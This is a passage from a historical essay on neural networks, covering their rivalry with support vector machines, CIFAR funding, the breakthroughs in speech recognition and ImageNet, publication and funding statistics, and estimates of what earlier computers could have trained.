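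Neural networks offer no such guarantee. In the exclusive-or network from the first section, one hidden neuron computes OR and the other computes AND. If the two neurons swap places, along with all their weights, the network still gives the right answers, so there are at least two perfect settings. If the error were bowl-shaped, the setting halfway between them would also be perfect. But at that setting both connections to the output have a weight of zero, so the network always answers 0. The error therefore rises between the two perfect settings, and in a larger network, a program that adjusts the weights step by step to reduce the error may stop at a setting much worse than the best one.

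One French researcher interviewed by Cardon and colleagues complained that reviewers kept raising the same objection, that neural networks "aren't convex". But support vector machines had good results as well as good theory. On handwritten digits they made nearly as few mistakes as LeCun's networks, although nobody had designed them for images. They also did very well with few training examples, and most datasets of the 1990s were small, so switching to them was sensible for many people.

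In their plain form, kernel methods scale poorly to large datasets because they compare every training example with every other. That takes about 86 million comparisons for the 9,298 postcode digits and 1.4 trillion for 1.2 million images.

A surviving document from March 1995, when opinion was turning, records two bets between Vapnik and Larry Jackel, who headed the department at Bell Labs. Vapnik bet Jackel a dinner that by 2005 nobody in their right mind would be using neural networks essentially like those of 1995. Jackel had bet him another dinner that by 2000 people would understand why large neural networks worked as well as they did. LeCun signed as witness and later judged that both men had lost.

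### Refused papers and scarce jobs

Cardon and colleagues date the bad years from 1995 to 2007. They write that institutional support became very rare and that conferences refused papers. Their evidence includes interviews with three anonymous French computer scientists who had taken part in the revival. One, who worked in computer vision, said nobody could publish a paper on a neural network until 2010. He also recalled that nobody in his laboratory wanted to have lunch with LeCun when he visited.

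Publication records contradict the broad version of this claim. The University of Toronto's list of Hinton's papers for 2006 includes one on neural networks in Science and another in Neural Computation. David Corfield, a philosopher who worked with machine-learning researchers in Tübingen, wrote *Back from NIPS 2006* (Corfield, 2006) just after attending NIPS, the field's main conference. It had looked to him as though kernel methods had superseded neural networks, but he noticed a recent revival of interest because of a new way to train deep ones, which Yoshua Bengio had presented there.

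Cardon and colleagues write that NIPS turned down the group's papers in 2007, and that the group responded by holding its own meeting at a Vancouver hotel and taking people there by road. The conference's own programme, NIPS's *Neuro-Thursday*, advertises a free "Deep Learning Satellite Meeting" on the afternoon of 6 December, with a bus from the meeting to the workshops in Whistler. The blog post *NIPS workshops extended to 3 days* also announces the meeting, explaining that there were too many interesting workshops for two days. In a comment on the post, a reader asks why the organisers had rejected the proposal for a deep learning workshop. NIPS therefore seems to have refused a workshop, perhaps for lack of room, and then helped to publicise its replacement, so the story that the conference drove out researchers with unorthodox views is at best half right.

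The computer vision researcher may have been right about his own field. He said that CVPR, its main conference, refused LeCun's papers. This is hard to check because conference reviews are normally confidential. But he also gave a reason other than fashion. LeCun would say that his ten-layer network matched the support vector machines, and his hosts would ask what the point was if it did no better. LeCun would answer that there was not enough data. The researcher also said that "nobody could get those machines to work" outside about five laboratories in the world.

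Hinton made a similar admission in an oral history for the University of Edinburgh (2024), where he said that for a long time neural networks "didn't work very well". He spent those years defending them, so he had little reason to exaggerate their faults.

Stories about jobs are even harder to test, because hiring committees do not publish their reasons. Ilya Sutskever, who was in Hinton's laboratory in the early 2000s, told Toronto Life that the lab had about ten students and that jobs and funding in AI were scarce. The leaders had secure posts: Hinton in Toronto, Bengio in Montreal, and LeCun at New York University from 2003. So did Jürgen Schmidhuber, who ran another group at a Swiss institute in Lugano. Any hardship probably fell more on students and on people deciding what to study.

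Accounts also differ on the dates. Communications of the ACM describes neural networks as new and exciting to computer scientists in the mid-1990s, when the University of Manchester was adding them to its second-year AI course. The Understanding AI history describes a Princeton course in the autumn of 2008 that left its writer thinking neural networks were a backwater. In Cardon and colleagues' own citation counts, neural networks overtake symbolic AI in the mid-1990s. The second decline was therefore mainly a loss of standing within machine learning and computer vision, much milder than the collapse of the 1960s.

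### Who paid in the lean years

Hinton left the United States for Toronto in 1987, partly because he objected to American computer scientists' involvement in the Star Wars missile defence programme. The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), which spends public and private money on long-term research, made him a fellow of its first programme, on AI and robotics. Sandusky (2024) writes in *Long-time CIFAR Fellow Geoffrey Hinton awarded 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics* that Canada's national research council for science and engineering also supported him. By 1992 his fellowship was named after Noranda, a mining company. From 1998 to 2001 he was in London setting up a research unit with money from the Gatsby charitable foundation.

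In 2004 Hinton, Bengio, David Fleet and others proposed a new CIFAR programme, Neural Computation and Adaptive Perception. About fifteen people, including biologists and computer scientists, made their case at a Vancouver hotel. Mel Silverman, a physician by training who recommended programmes for funding, later recalled that the applicants called themselves "kind of weird" and that the room went quiet when Hinton spoke. CIFAR gave the programme about 10 million dollars over ten years. Split equally among fifteen people, that is roughly 67,000 dollars each per year, enough for a student or two.

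The proposal was for funding to study how the brain learns and interprets what it sees, and to build machines that learn in similar ways. The subject matter stayed broad. The programme of CIFAR's *Neural Computation & Adaptive Perception Summer School* (2007) lists lectures by Hinton and Bengio on deep networks, and others on biological vision, binocular rivalry and illusions of lightness.

Cardon and colleagues write that CIFAR was the group's only source of support. This cannot be literally true, because the group also had support from the national research council, the universities that paid the salaries and the companies that hired LeCun. The claim also suits CIFAR, which is a reason to read Sandusky's article, published by the institute, with caution. For example, she describes 1987 as a time of widespread scepticism, when it was the height of the first revival. CIFAR may still have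 been the only funder in 2004 paying for a group of this kind to work together.

### Layer-by-layer training and speech recognition

Deep networks were hard to train with backpropagation because the error signal shrank as it passed back through the layers. At each layer, the program multiplies the signal by the slope of the unit's curve, which was 0.16 in the first section's example and is never more than 0.25. After five layers, the product of these slopes is at most 0.25⁵, or about one thousandth. Unless large weights make up for this, the layers nearest the input hardly learn.

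Hinton, Simon Osindero and Yee-Whye Teh published a way round the problem in 2006. They trained one layer at a time, as Ivakhnenko had, but without using labels. A layer of hidden units receives an image and then recreates the image from its own activity. The weight between an input unit and a hidden unit rises if the two are on together more often with the real image than with the recreated one, and falls if they are on together less often. When the first layer can recreate images well, its activity becomes the data for the second layer, and so on upward. A final round of training then uses the correct labels to adjust all the layers.

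On a standard test of 10,000 handwritten digits, their network misclassified 1.25 per cent, against 1.4 per cent for a support vector machine. A difference of about fifteen digits could not have persuaded many sceptics. For researchers who already believed in deep networks, the result mattered mainly because it showed that such a network could be trained at all.

They got a much stronger result in speech recognition. In 2009 Hinton and two students began a summer project at Microsoft. Within months, according to Metz in Communications of the ACM, they matched a system the company had worked on for more than a decade. A third student took the method to Google, which soon put it on Android phones. Hinton's group had used graphics cards from the chip maker Nvidia, and he recalled telling a thousand researchers at a conference to buy them. He then asked Nvidia for a free one, and the company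 refused.

Groups at Toronto, Microsoft, Google and IBM published their results together in 2012. On a test of recorded telephone conversations, the older method got 27.4 per cent of words wrong after training on 309 hours of speech, while a deep neural network trained on the same amount got 18.5 per cent wrong. The older method needed about 2,000 hours to do as well. Three of the groups were large companies with well-tuned systems of their own, so the comparison was fair. Much of the speech industry had thus accepted neural networks before most computer vision researchers took notice.

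### Traffic signs and ImageNet

In Lugano, Dan Ciresan and colleagues in Schmidhuber's laboratory trained convolutional networks on graphics cards with plain backpropagation, without pretraining the layers. In 2011 they won a contest to identify German traffic signs, getting 99.46 per cent correct. People who took the same test averaged 98.84 per cent. They also won a contest in reading handwritten Chinese characters that year. Both tasks were narrow and used small, neatly cropped images, which may be why the results made less of an impression than the ImageNet contest did a year later.

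ImageNet was itself an unfashionable project. Fei-Fei Li began it at Princeton in 2007, when most of her colleagues thought a better method would help more than extra pictures. Understanding AI reports that a mentor told her she had taken the idea "way too far". She first planned to pay undergraduates to label the images, but calculated that this would take more than 18 years. Workers hired over the internet labeled 14 million images in two years, with three people checking each one. CVPR accepted the paper in 2009, but only as a poster.

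To attract attention, Li turned part of the collection into an annual contest with 1,000 categories and about 1.2 million training images. A program could make five guesses for each test image, and the image counted as an error if none of them was right. Support vector machines won in 2010 and 2011, and the second winner barely improved on the first. In these entries, people had designed the features, such as the directions of edges within a small patch, and the machine learned only how to combine them.

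AlexNet, the 2012 entry from Alex Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, was a convolutional network of LeCun's type with eight layers and 60 million weights. The document-reading network LeCun described in 1998 had seven layers and 60,000 weights. Krizhevsky split the training between two Nvidia GTX 580 graphics cards, made for video games, and it took five to six days. AlexNet's error rate was 15.3 per cent, compared with 26.2 per cent for the runner-up.

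The team did not use the layer-by-layer pretraining of 2006. They had replaced the smooth curve in each unit with a simpler function, which passes on a positive sum unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. Fukushima had used this function in 1969. Its slope is 1 for a positive sum, so the error signal does not fade as it does with the smooth curve. With this function and more than a million labelled images, ordinary backpropagation was enough to train the network.

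The witness in Cardon and colleagues' history described the computer vision researchers whose approach lost to AlexNet in 2012 as "people who had the idea that you have to understand". He said they wanted to explain each step of their design, which AlexNet's builders could not do for theirs. The losing approach was therefore easier to interpret, and it had about ten years of careful work behind it.

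### Checking a recollection against the results

The same witness gave Cardon and colleagues his account in March 2018, more than five years after the contest. Readers can check his figures against the official results and the team's paper.

| | Recollection | Official results and the team's paper |
|---|---|---|
| Winning error | 17% | 15.3%, or 16.4% without extra training images |
| Best rival's error | 27.03% | 26.2% |
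| Gap | "10 points" | 10.9 points |
| Weights in the network | 100 million | 60 million |

He was right about who won and roughly how large the gap was, but he got every exact figure wrong, including those he gave to two decimal places. The 17 per cent may come from a different test, since the team's paper reports an error of 17.0 per cent on the images from the 2010 contest.

His description of Krizhevsky was less accurate. He recalled Krizhevsky as an unknown who knew nothing about computer vision and was locked in a room until the program worked. Krizhevsky had in fact been training networks to recognise small photographs for several years, and had helped assemble CIFAR-10, a well-known collection of them named after the institute. Accounts of LeCun's remarks after the talk also differ. The witness recalled him joking that AlexNet was the same as his own models of the 1980s, while Metz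 reports that he called it a turning point and proof, and he may well have said both.

If an eyewitness is this unreliable about figures after five years, the researchers Olazaran interviewed about events a quarter-century earlier deserve no more trust on such details. In both sets of interviews, the parts that make the best stories, about outcasts and sudden conversions, need the most support from documents.

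### What the Canadian grant bought

CIFAR's money mainly paid for researchers to meet. Hinton told the University of Toronto that the small unofficial gatherings before the annual Vancouver conference were very important because the group could discuss unpublished ideas there. LeCun and Bengio belonged to the programme, as did Andrew Ng, who later helped bring neural networks to Google. The first summer school, in 2005, took 28 students for a week, and students unsure whether to work on neural networks could see that other capable people did.

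CIFAR also renewed the programme repeatedly. Its page *Learning in Machines & Brains*, titled with the programme's present name, lists renewals in 2008, 2014, 2019 and 2025, and its page *Geoffrey Hinton* gives his term as director as 2004 to 2013. The members therefore had time to pursue a method that misclassified only fifteen fewer digits in 10,000 than its rivals. A funder that insisted on clear results within three years might well have ended its support.

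The grant is less closely connected to the success of 2012 than CIFAR suggests. The programme's best-known technical result, layer-by-layer training, helped with speech recognition and revived interest in neural networks, but AlexNet did not use it. Schmidhuber's group was not part of the programme when it won its contests. AlexNet also needed a large collection of labelled images, which Li paid for out of a strained research budget, and graphics cards that outsiders could program. Nvidia spent billions of dollars on these cards for science and video games, far more than anyone was spending on neural networks.

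It is also unclear what the members would have done without the money. Hinton, LeCun and Bengio had known one another for years, held university posts and had already kept working through worse times. But the students who did much of the work in speech and on ImageNet had to decide in the early 2000s whether to join an unpopular field, and the programme may have influenced some of them. Answering the question would require a comparison with a similar group that applied for such a grant and did not get it.

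The grant paid off. After the contest, Hinton, Krizhevsky and Sutskever formed a company, which Google bought for 44 million dollars, several times what the whole programme had cost over ten years. But a planning document from Industry Canada, the federal ministry that helped to fund CIFAR, lists eleven other programmes for 2006–07, including cosmology, nanoelectronics, genetic networks and "successful societies". To know how often patient funding of this kind succeeds, one would have to follow up those eleven as well.

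## Counts of papers, members and money, then and now

Counts of publications, members and budgets are a check on memories of the years when neural networks were out of favor. By these counts, neural networks did almost disappear from mainstream American AI in the 1970s, but the late 1990s were much less bleak than the people who lived through them remember.

### What the Web of Science search measured

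In February 2018, Cardon and colleagues ran two keyword searches of the Web of Science, a database of academic publications. One used terms from symbolic AI, such as "expert system", "theorem prover" and the names of the programming languages Lisp and Prolog, and found 65,522 publications. The other used terms such as "perceptron", "backprop" and "deep learning", and found 106,278. They then counted the works that each set of publications cited and plotted the ratio of the two counts from 1935 to 2005. Connectionist works lead in the early years, symbolic works lead from the mid-1960s to the early 1990s, and connectionist works clearly lead again from the mid-1990s.

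The 1960s change fits the dates that Widrow, Rosen and Nilsson gave Olazaran. The 1990s change is harder to accept because it comes at the start of what one of the historians' interviewees called "a colossal winter".

Part of the explanation is hindsight, because the graph seems to date each work by when it appeared, regardless of when later authors cited it. Connectionism leads in the 1940s, before anyone had built a perceptron, so papers from that decade cannot have matched the search terms. If so, a 1997 paper that few people read at the time but thousands cited in the 2010s would strengthen connectionism's position in 1997. The historians collected their data six years after AlexNet, when such citations were plentiful. They also write that connectionism regained its lead in the mid-1990s "under the banner of deep learning", although they date that term to 2006.

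The connectionist set is also 1.6 times as large as the other, so it has more citing papers. Cardon and colleagues divide both counts by the total number of publications in the database, but this does not change the ratio between them.

The searches count some irrelevant papers and miss some relevant ones. "Minimax" is also a term in statistics and game theory, and "lisp" is also a speech impediment, so both terms can pick up papers unrelated to AI. The connectionist search includes "artificial neural network" but not plain "neural network", so it probably misses many papers from the years in dispute. It would also count a paper by an engineer who used an artificial neural network to predict river levels and had no interest in AI. According to Communications of the ACM, companies in the 1990s kept building systems out of coded rules but called them "business logic". A search for "expert system"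 would miss that work, which makes symbolic methods look more thoroughly abandoned than they were.

The biggest omission is the support vector machine, which neither search included. The graph therefore compares neural networks with expert systems and logic programming, which were in decline by the mid-1990s, but not with the method that was replacing neural networks in machine-learning laboratories.

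Another of the historians' charts has the same limitation. It maps the 100 most cited authors in 27,656 publications that mention artificial intelligence, linking authors cited in the same papers. An algorithm split the map into two communities and put Vapnik in the same one as LeCun and Hinton. The dispute between neural networks and support vector machines took place within this community, which as a whole was gaining on symbolic AI. Neural networks could therefore overtake symbolic AI in the 1990s and still be out of fashion among researchers in their own community.

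### AI grew in the 1970s without neural networks

Membership of SIGART, the AI group within the ACM, a large computing society, roughly doubled between 1969 and 1973, to 1,241. It then grew by about 23 per cent a year, to 3,500 by the middle of 1978. The ACM as a whole grew by less than half between 1969 and 1978, by which time one member in eleven belonged to SIGART. Thomas Haigh's *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’*, in Communications of the ACM, uses SIGART's membership to dispute that the years from 1974 to 1980 were the first AI winter, as popular histories often describe them.

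Joining a society is much easier than getting a research post, and some of these members worked in other fields and were only curious about AI. Haigh also accepts that the few laboratories with large DARPA contracts may have had a hard time. Their researchers wrote most of the memoirs, so people may have mistaken their troubles for those of the whole field. But the group nearly tripled in size in five years, which doesn't suggest a general collapse in interest.

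These figures cover all of AI, which was overwhelmingly symbolic in the 1970s. They make the neglect of neural networks look more severe, because neural networks were missing from a field that was adding members quickly. If all of AI had been shrinking, the neglect might have been part of a general decline.

A small circle still had great influence over that field. Nearly 1,000 people registered for the international AI conference of 1977, but six of its nine invited papers came from Simon, Minsky, John McCarthy, two of Simon's former students and a student of one of those students. McCarthy, who had coined the term "artificial intelligence", favoured the symbolic approach, as Simon and Minsky did.

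### What students read

Textbooks record what a field considers worth teaching. In *How the AI Boom Went Bust* (Communications of the ACM), Haigh identifies seven AI textbooks published between 1971 and 1977. All eight authors had degrees from MIT or Stanford, and Minsky had supervised three of their doctoral theses. The most widely adopted textbook, by Patrick Winston of MIT, appeared in 1977 and never mentioned neural networks, although Winston specialised in machine learning and computer vision.

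Elaine Rich's 1983 textbook dismissed neural networks in two sentences. Rich wrote that there had been many attempts to build learning programs from a random network and that "none of them have met with any degree of success". Fukushima had published his neural network, the neocognitron, in 1980.

These books reached far more people than earlier ones could have. American universities awarded 15,121 bachelor's degrees in computer science in 1980–81, compared with 2,388 ten years before. Not all of these students took a course in AI, but those who did could finish it without learning that neural networks existed. This may partly explain why so few newcomers tried neural networks after Widrow and the SRI group gave up.

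Textbooks also lag behind research, and their authors decide what counts as AI. One of Haigh's seven is a 1973 book on pattern recognition by Duda and Hart, both of whom Olazaran interviewed. Engineering schools continued related work under the name "pattern recognition", so counting only books with "artificial intelligence" in the title would exaggerate the gap.

The position had improved by 1995, when Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig published the textbook that soon became standard around the world. According to Communications of the ACM, one of its 27 chapters covered neural networks. That was much more than two dismissive sentences, but still under 4 per cent of the chapters for an approach that would dominate the field within twenty years.

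### The winter of the expert systems

Haigh accepts that a real AI winter began in the late 1980s and lasted about two decades. It was mainly a slump in expert systems, programs that imitate a specialist by applying if-then rules. To build one, an engineer interviewed the specialist, wrote down candidate rules, ran them on test cases and traced each mistake to the rules that caused it.

The showpiece expert system was XCON, which configured orders for the computer maker DEC. It began with 480 rules, and DEC claimed that XCON and a related system saved more than 40 million dollars a year. But according to Communications of the ACM, by 1989 the company had 59 technical staff maintaining its expert systems. Other companies found that programs meant to replace scarce experts required hiring new ones, which few could afford. Most of the market disappeared. Cardon and colleagues add that buyers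 often needed exorbitantly priced special workstations, just as ordinary personal computers were becoming cheap and powerful.

Combined attendance at AI conferences fell sharply from its peak in 1986, reached its lowest point around 1999 and fully recovered only in the early 2010s. These figures mostly reflect researchers who didn't work on neural networks, so they are a poor guide to when neural networks were out of fashion. The two main conferences of the 1980s covered AI in general, but most of the work at both was symbolic. Neural-network researchers had their own conference, NIPS, from 1987, and by the 2010s it was much larger than the American AI association's annual meeting. When the chair of the main European AI conference invited machine-learning specialists to join its programme committee in 2011, few were interested.

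The slump may have helped neural networks. Haigh writes that the loss of faith in the dominant methods left room for new ideas, and the first revival of neural networks began just before the market for expert systems failed. "AI winter" is a poor label for the periods when neural networks struggled, because they lost ground in the 1960s and 1970s while AI was growing and regained some of it in the late 1980s while AI as a whole was heading for trouble.

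People still confuse the history of AI with the history of neural networks. Language Log's *Chomsky and the origins of AI research* (2026) quotes a Financial Times profile of LeCun from January 2026 that treats "AI research" and "neural networks" in the 1980s as the same thing and calls it "practically a dead field". One reader replied that he had taken an AI course around 1986, when funders were still "shoveling money at it", and that Bell Labs had still hired LeCun. The reader was right about AI, but the profile was closer to the truth about neural networks, at least until the mid-1980s.

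### Public money in the 1980s

Most public money for AI in the 1980s went to symbolic approaches. Japan's Fifth Generation Project, which included an effort to let people use computers in ordinary language, alarmed American politicians. Edward Feigenbaum, the Stanford professor who had pioneered expert systems, campaigned for a national programme in response. He also co-founded three companies, so he stood to gain from such a programme. Britain set up the Alvey project, and several European countries joined in a programme called ESPRIT.

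DARPA launched its Strategic Computing Initiative in 1983 and promised Congress direct military uses, including a self-driving vehicle. The planners assumed that existing methods for expert systems, language and vision were good enough and only needed faster computers. The programme's work on speech recognition went well, but DARPA gave up on the vehicle at the end of 1987 and then moved its computing money towards large numerical calculations.

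DARPA did not start a programme for neural networks until around 1988, about five years after Strategic Computing began. By then, the expert systems it had backed were already disappointing people. This timing suggests that DARPA responded to the revival of neural networks rather than causing it, although other agencies had funded Rumelhart and Hinton earlier.

Cyc, Lenat's attempt to write down common sense, shows roughly how much money symbolic AI could attract. Haigh reports that Lenat received more than 500 million dollars and 400 researchers from an industrial consortium that the American government sponsored to compete with Japan. These figures may be too high, perhaps because they describe the whole consortium. Four hundred people working for ten years would be 4,000 person-years, twice what Lenat thought it would take to encode an entire encyclopedia, yet Cyc was far from finished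 when it left the consortium in 1994. Even a tenth of the money would be five times what CIFAR gave its neural-network programme over ten years, and adjusting for inflation would widen the gap.

Budget figures from this history need care because they change as historians copy them. Olazaran gives Fleck's figure of 75 per cent as ARPA's share of American AI funding, but Cardon and colleagues give it as the share of ARPA and Air Force money for AI that went to MIT, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford. Both could be true, but it would be quite a coincidence for the two shares to be the same.

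### The variety of topics from 2012 to 2020

Neural networks are now the dominant approach to AI, and several groups have tried to measure how much research still goes into other approaches. Klinger and colleagues identified the AI papers among 1.84 million papers posted to a public archive by August 2020. AI papers made up a fifth of those posted in the first half of 2020. The researchers then used a program to sort the vocabulary of the AI papers' abstracts into topics.

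One of their measures of diversity is the sum of *p*ᵢ*p*ⱼ*d*ᵢⱼ over every pair of topics, where *p*ᵢ and *p*ⱼ are the topics' shares of the field and *d*ᵢⱼ is the distance between them, meaning how different they are. In a field with just two topics that are completely different, the distance is 1. If each has half the papers, the pair contributes 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If one has 90 per cent, the pair contributes 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09.

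On this measure, the diversity of AI research rose strongly after 2012, then stagnated from 2017 to 2020. The result held up when the researchers changed how they selected papers and defined topics, although some of those versions showed a decline after 2017.

Variety was able to increase even as one method took over, because the measure concerns topics, and researchers who all use neural networks may work on medical scans, adverts or self-driving cars. The more relevant finding for neglected approaches is that topics associated with symbolic techniques lost share over the period.

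Klinger and colleagues also blame companies for some of the narrowness. In random samples of 1,000 papers, research involving companies was less diverse than the rest on every measure. The evidence is weaker when they compare individual organisations and allow for how many papers each one published. Only 5 of their 18 calculations then show a difference between companies and other institutions that is statistically significant at the 5 per cent level, and companies are narrower in all five. MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Carnegie Mellon were among the narrowest organisations, along with Google and Microsoft.

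### Counts from 2025 and 2026

Those data end before the boom in large language models, the neural networks behind today's chatbots. Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, examined 2.5 million full papers in five disciplines from 2015 to 2025. They measured how much the wording of two papers differs, from 0 for complete overlap to 1 for none, and averaged this over many pairs from the same year. In mathematics and physics the average hardly changed. In computer science it fell almost in a straight line, so papers became more alike. The fall began well before chatbots appeared and slowed slightly after 2021. Bekkerman and colleagues attribute the fall to researchers gathering around deep learning and generative AI.

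This need not contradict the earlier finding that variety within AI rose until 2017. If AI papers go from 20 to 60 per cent of computer science, the chance that two papers picked at random are both about AI rises from 4 to 36 per cent. Computer science as a whole can then become more uniform while AI itself does not. (The percentages are only an illustration.)

Some of the fall may also come from changes in how people write papers. In medicine and biology, Bekkerman and colleagues found a similar decline and traced much of it to standard passages about licences and authors' roles. The decline largely disappeared when they removed 105 such phrases. They did not make this correction for computer science, where papers have also become more uniform in layout. The share with a section headed "Related Work", for example, rose from 32 to 66 per cent.

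Counts of individual topics are easier to interpret. In *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*, Khanbayov and Kurban (2026) sorted 80,814 papers by keyword from five leading conferences, including CVPR and NeurIPS (formerly NIPS). In every year through 2022, fewer than 340 papers had a keyword containing "language model". The table compares later counts for that group with counts for some much smaller topics. The percentages are calculated from the 2025 total of 19,800 papers.

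| Topic | Papers in 2023 | Papers in 2025 | Share in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models | 944 | 3,720 | 18.8% |
| Diffusion models (used to generate images) | 757 | 2,101 | 10.6% |
| Mechanistic interpretability | 13 | 100 | 0.5% |
| State space models | 3 | 42 | 0.2% |
| World models | 4 | 40 | 0.2% |

The table overstates the gap because the first two rows combine several related keywords, while the others each count one label. The label "large language models" alone had about 1,296 papers in 2025, or 6.5 per cent, which is still thirteen times as many as mechanistic interpretability.

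None of the small topics competes with neural networks the way neural networks competed with symbolic AI. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability take a trained network and try to work out what its parts do. A state space model is usually a kind of neural network that handles long texts with less computation than the transformer, the standard design for language models. World models learn to predict how an environment will change after an action, and researchers generally build these from neural networks too. The broader label "interpretability" is among the twenty leading topics, but it can refer either to readable models or to explanations of opaque ones. Symbolic and neurosymbolic AI are not among the twenty.

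The field is now so large that a share of half a per cent amounts to 100 papers a year at five selective conferences. Khanbayov and Kurban also leave out workshops, where new topics often appear first. An approach can therefore be tiny relative to its rivals and still have enough people to make progress. Comparing shares across decades is risky because neural networks had their small share in 1975 when the whole field was small.

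Fast growth does not guarantee further growth either. Khanbayov and Kurban devised a test for topics about to take off, based on how new they were, how fast they were growing and how widely they had spread, and applied it to the counts for 2022. Of the 71 topics that passed, 19 had at least tripled by 2025. That is about one in four, twice the rate among all 223 topics they followed, of which 30 tripled or more. Mechanistic interpretability passes the same test on the figures for 2025, but even if its paper count triples again, that will not show that the research has produced results.

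A decline in papers also does not always mean that an approach is losing. *How Does Research Evolve?* (2026) compared 2019–2021 with 2022–2024 and found that the five topics in steepest decline all belonged to machine learning. They included classical statistical inference, the theory of fairness and the training of deep networks. Researchers were still training deep networks, but had most likely stopped treating this as a subject in its own right. Offline reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from recorded behaviour, was also listed as declining, yet Khanbayov and Kurban's counts for it grew 1.6-fold after 2022. The choice of labels and conferences can evidently reverse the trend for a middling topic, but it could not explain a gap as wide as the one between language models and symbolic AI.

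### Money today

Paper counts probably understate how concentrated the field is on neural networks, because research on them costs much more per paper. The largest technology companies now spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year, much of it on data centres and chips for training and running neural networks. Research on interpretable models has no comparable budget, and its funding is hard to total because it is spread over many fields and small grants.

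In data from Klinger and colleagues up to 2020, papers involving companies were more likely than others to concern language, vision and the hardware for deep learning, and less likely to concern symbolic techniques or statistical methods other than neural networks. This suggests that research on alternatives relied more on universities and public grants, as neural network research did in Canada. Some of this research needs little equipment, since a decision tree can run on a laptop, but testing whether a readable model keeps improving at the size of a modern language model would require a budget closer to a company's.

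According to a profile quoted on Language Log, LeCun has stepped down from Meta, founded a start-up and become a critic of large language models. But he still believes, as he did in the 1980s, that intelligence comes from learning, and he is looking for a better kind of neural network. He also has a Turing Award and spent years in charge of Meta's AI research, while Rosenblatt could not raise the money to finish Tobermory. If LeCun's company succeeds, it will show that language models were not the only good use of neural networks, but its success or failure would be little evidence for or against models that people can read.

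## Re-run experiments and cost estimates on whether success could have come earlier

More money in 1970 or 1990 could have paid for researchers, computer time and labelled examples, but not for the graphics cards of 2010, which did not yet exist. How much earlier neural networks could have succeeded therefore depends on the task, because reading digits, playing backgammon and recognising photographs needed very different amounts of computation and data.

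### A digit network from 1989, rebuilt in 2022

In 2022 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy rebuilt the digit-recognition network that LeCun's team had trained at Bell Labs in 1989. He tried to match the old result, then looked at how much discoveries made since 1989 would have improved it. His code is public, and Chameleon's *Reproducing "Deep Neural Nets"* (2023) turns the exercise into lessons for students.

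The network was tiny by current standards, with about 1,000 units and 9,760 weights. LeCun's team trained it on 7,291 images of 16 by 16 pixels and tested it on another 2,007. Going through the training images 23 times took three days on a Sun workstation. Karpathy's laptop did the same in about 90 seconds, almost 3,000 times faster.

He could not copy the original network exactly. The old images seem to have disappeared, so he shrank digits from a later collection, and he guessed at details that the 1989 paper leaves out, such as how two of the layers connect. Although the two networks were meant to be the same, his made 82 mistakes on the test digits and the original made 102, so small differences in the table below don't mean much.

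| Version | Training images | Mistakes on 2,007 test digits |
|---|---|---|
| 1989 design, rebuilt | 7,291 | 82 |
| With a modern measure of error | 7,291 | 87 |
| Also with a modern rule for adjusting weights | 7,291 | 72 |
| Also with images shifted by up to one point | 7,291 | 43 |
| Also with dropout and a simpler unit function | 7,291 | 32 |
| 1989 design, more data | 50,000 | 54 |
| All the newer methods, more data | 50,000 | 24 |

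(Dropout means switching off some units at random at each step of training, so that the network cannot rely too much on any one of them.)

The newer methods alone cut the mistakes by 61 per cent, more data alone cut them by 34 per cent, and the two together cut them by 71 per cent. The largest single improvement, from 72 mistakes to 43, came from shifting the training images slightly up, down or sideways. LeCun's team already had the mathematics for this, and a larger field might well have found the technique sooner. The same may not be true of dropout, which researchers introduced only around 2012.

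Karpathy had the advantage of knowing which ideas had worked for other people. He also seems to have judged each change on the same test digits, which probably makes the later figures look a little too good.

The gains also required more computing. Karpathy estimated that the newer methods would have lengthened training from three days to almost twelve. The run with more data processed 5 million images instead of 168,000, which would have taken about three months on the Sun workstation. He concluded that in 1989 he would eventually have needed a bigger computer to make further progress.

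### The digit network on a computer of 1969

Karpathy's figures also make it possible to estimate how long the same training would have taken twenty years earlier. Running one image forward through the network takes about 64,000 multiplications, each followed by an addition. The backward pass takes roughly twice as many operations as the forward pass, so one training step takes about 64,000 × 2 × 3 = 384,000 operations. Training goes through the 7,291 images 23 times, which makes 167,693 steps and a total of about 6.4 × 10¹⁰ operations.

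The Control Data 7600, the fastest computer of 1969, sold for about $5 million. By the usual estimates, it ran around 10 million operations a second on well-written programs, so the training would have taken less than two hours. If the machine lasted five years, two hours of its time would have cost about $200, excluding staff and electricity.

The data would not have been a problem either. Someone labelling ten digits a minute could have finished the training set in about twelve hours. In 1967, Amari had proposed a way to train all the layers of a network, although the design LeCun used drew heavily on Fukushima's work of 1980.

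Somebody could therefore have built this network earlier with the machines and data of the time, but they would have had to combine ideas that few people were working on and have access to a computer that only a few institutions owned. Of the three tasks, reading digits is the best evidence that neglect delayed the field by many years.

### Could TD-Gammon have run in the 1960s?

TD-Gammon, described in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995), was a neural network that learned backgammon by playing against itself. Given a position, it estimated each side's chances. To choose a move, it scored every position it could reach and picked the best. Training adjusted the weights to bring each estimate closer to the next one, and the final estimate closer to the actual result of the game.

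The best version that received only the raw board had 40 hidden units and played 200,000 training games. It reached a strong intermediate level. Tesauro then added inputs for expert concepts, such as the strength of a blockade, and later versions with these inputs came close to the best human players.

In an online discussion of Yuxi Liu's essay on the perceptron controversy, one participant estimated that training TD-Gammon took about 2 × 10¹³ operations. The participant argued that this would have taken about a day on hardware from around 1970.

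The number of operations is plausible. With 198 inputs, 40 hidden units and 4 outputs, the network has about 8,000 weights, so scoring one position takes about 16,000 operations. A player has about 20 legal moves per turn, and a normal game lasts 50 to 60 turns. Over 200,000 games, that gives

16,000 × 20 × 55 × 200,000 ≈ 3.5 × 10¹² operations.

Adjusting the weights adds perhaps another 50%. The early games also ran to hundreds or thousands of turns because both sides moved at random, so the total could range from about 5 × 10¹² to the participant's figure.

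The price is the weak part of the estimate. The participant assumed that one dollar bought a million operations a second in 1970, and that $10,000 of hardware would finish the training in a day. These assumptions contradict each other, because at that price $10,000 would buy 10¹⁰ operations a second and the training would take 2,000 seconds, or about 33 minutes.

The real price was far higher. For the Control Data 7600, 5 million dollars divided by 10 million operations a second comes to 500,000 dollars for each million operations a second, half a million times the participant's figure. The corrected estimate is

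2 × 10¹³ ÷ 10⁷ = 2 × 10⁶ seconds, or about 23 days.
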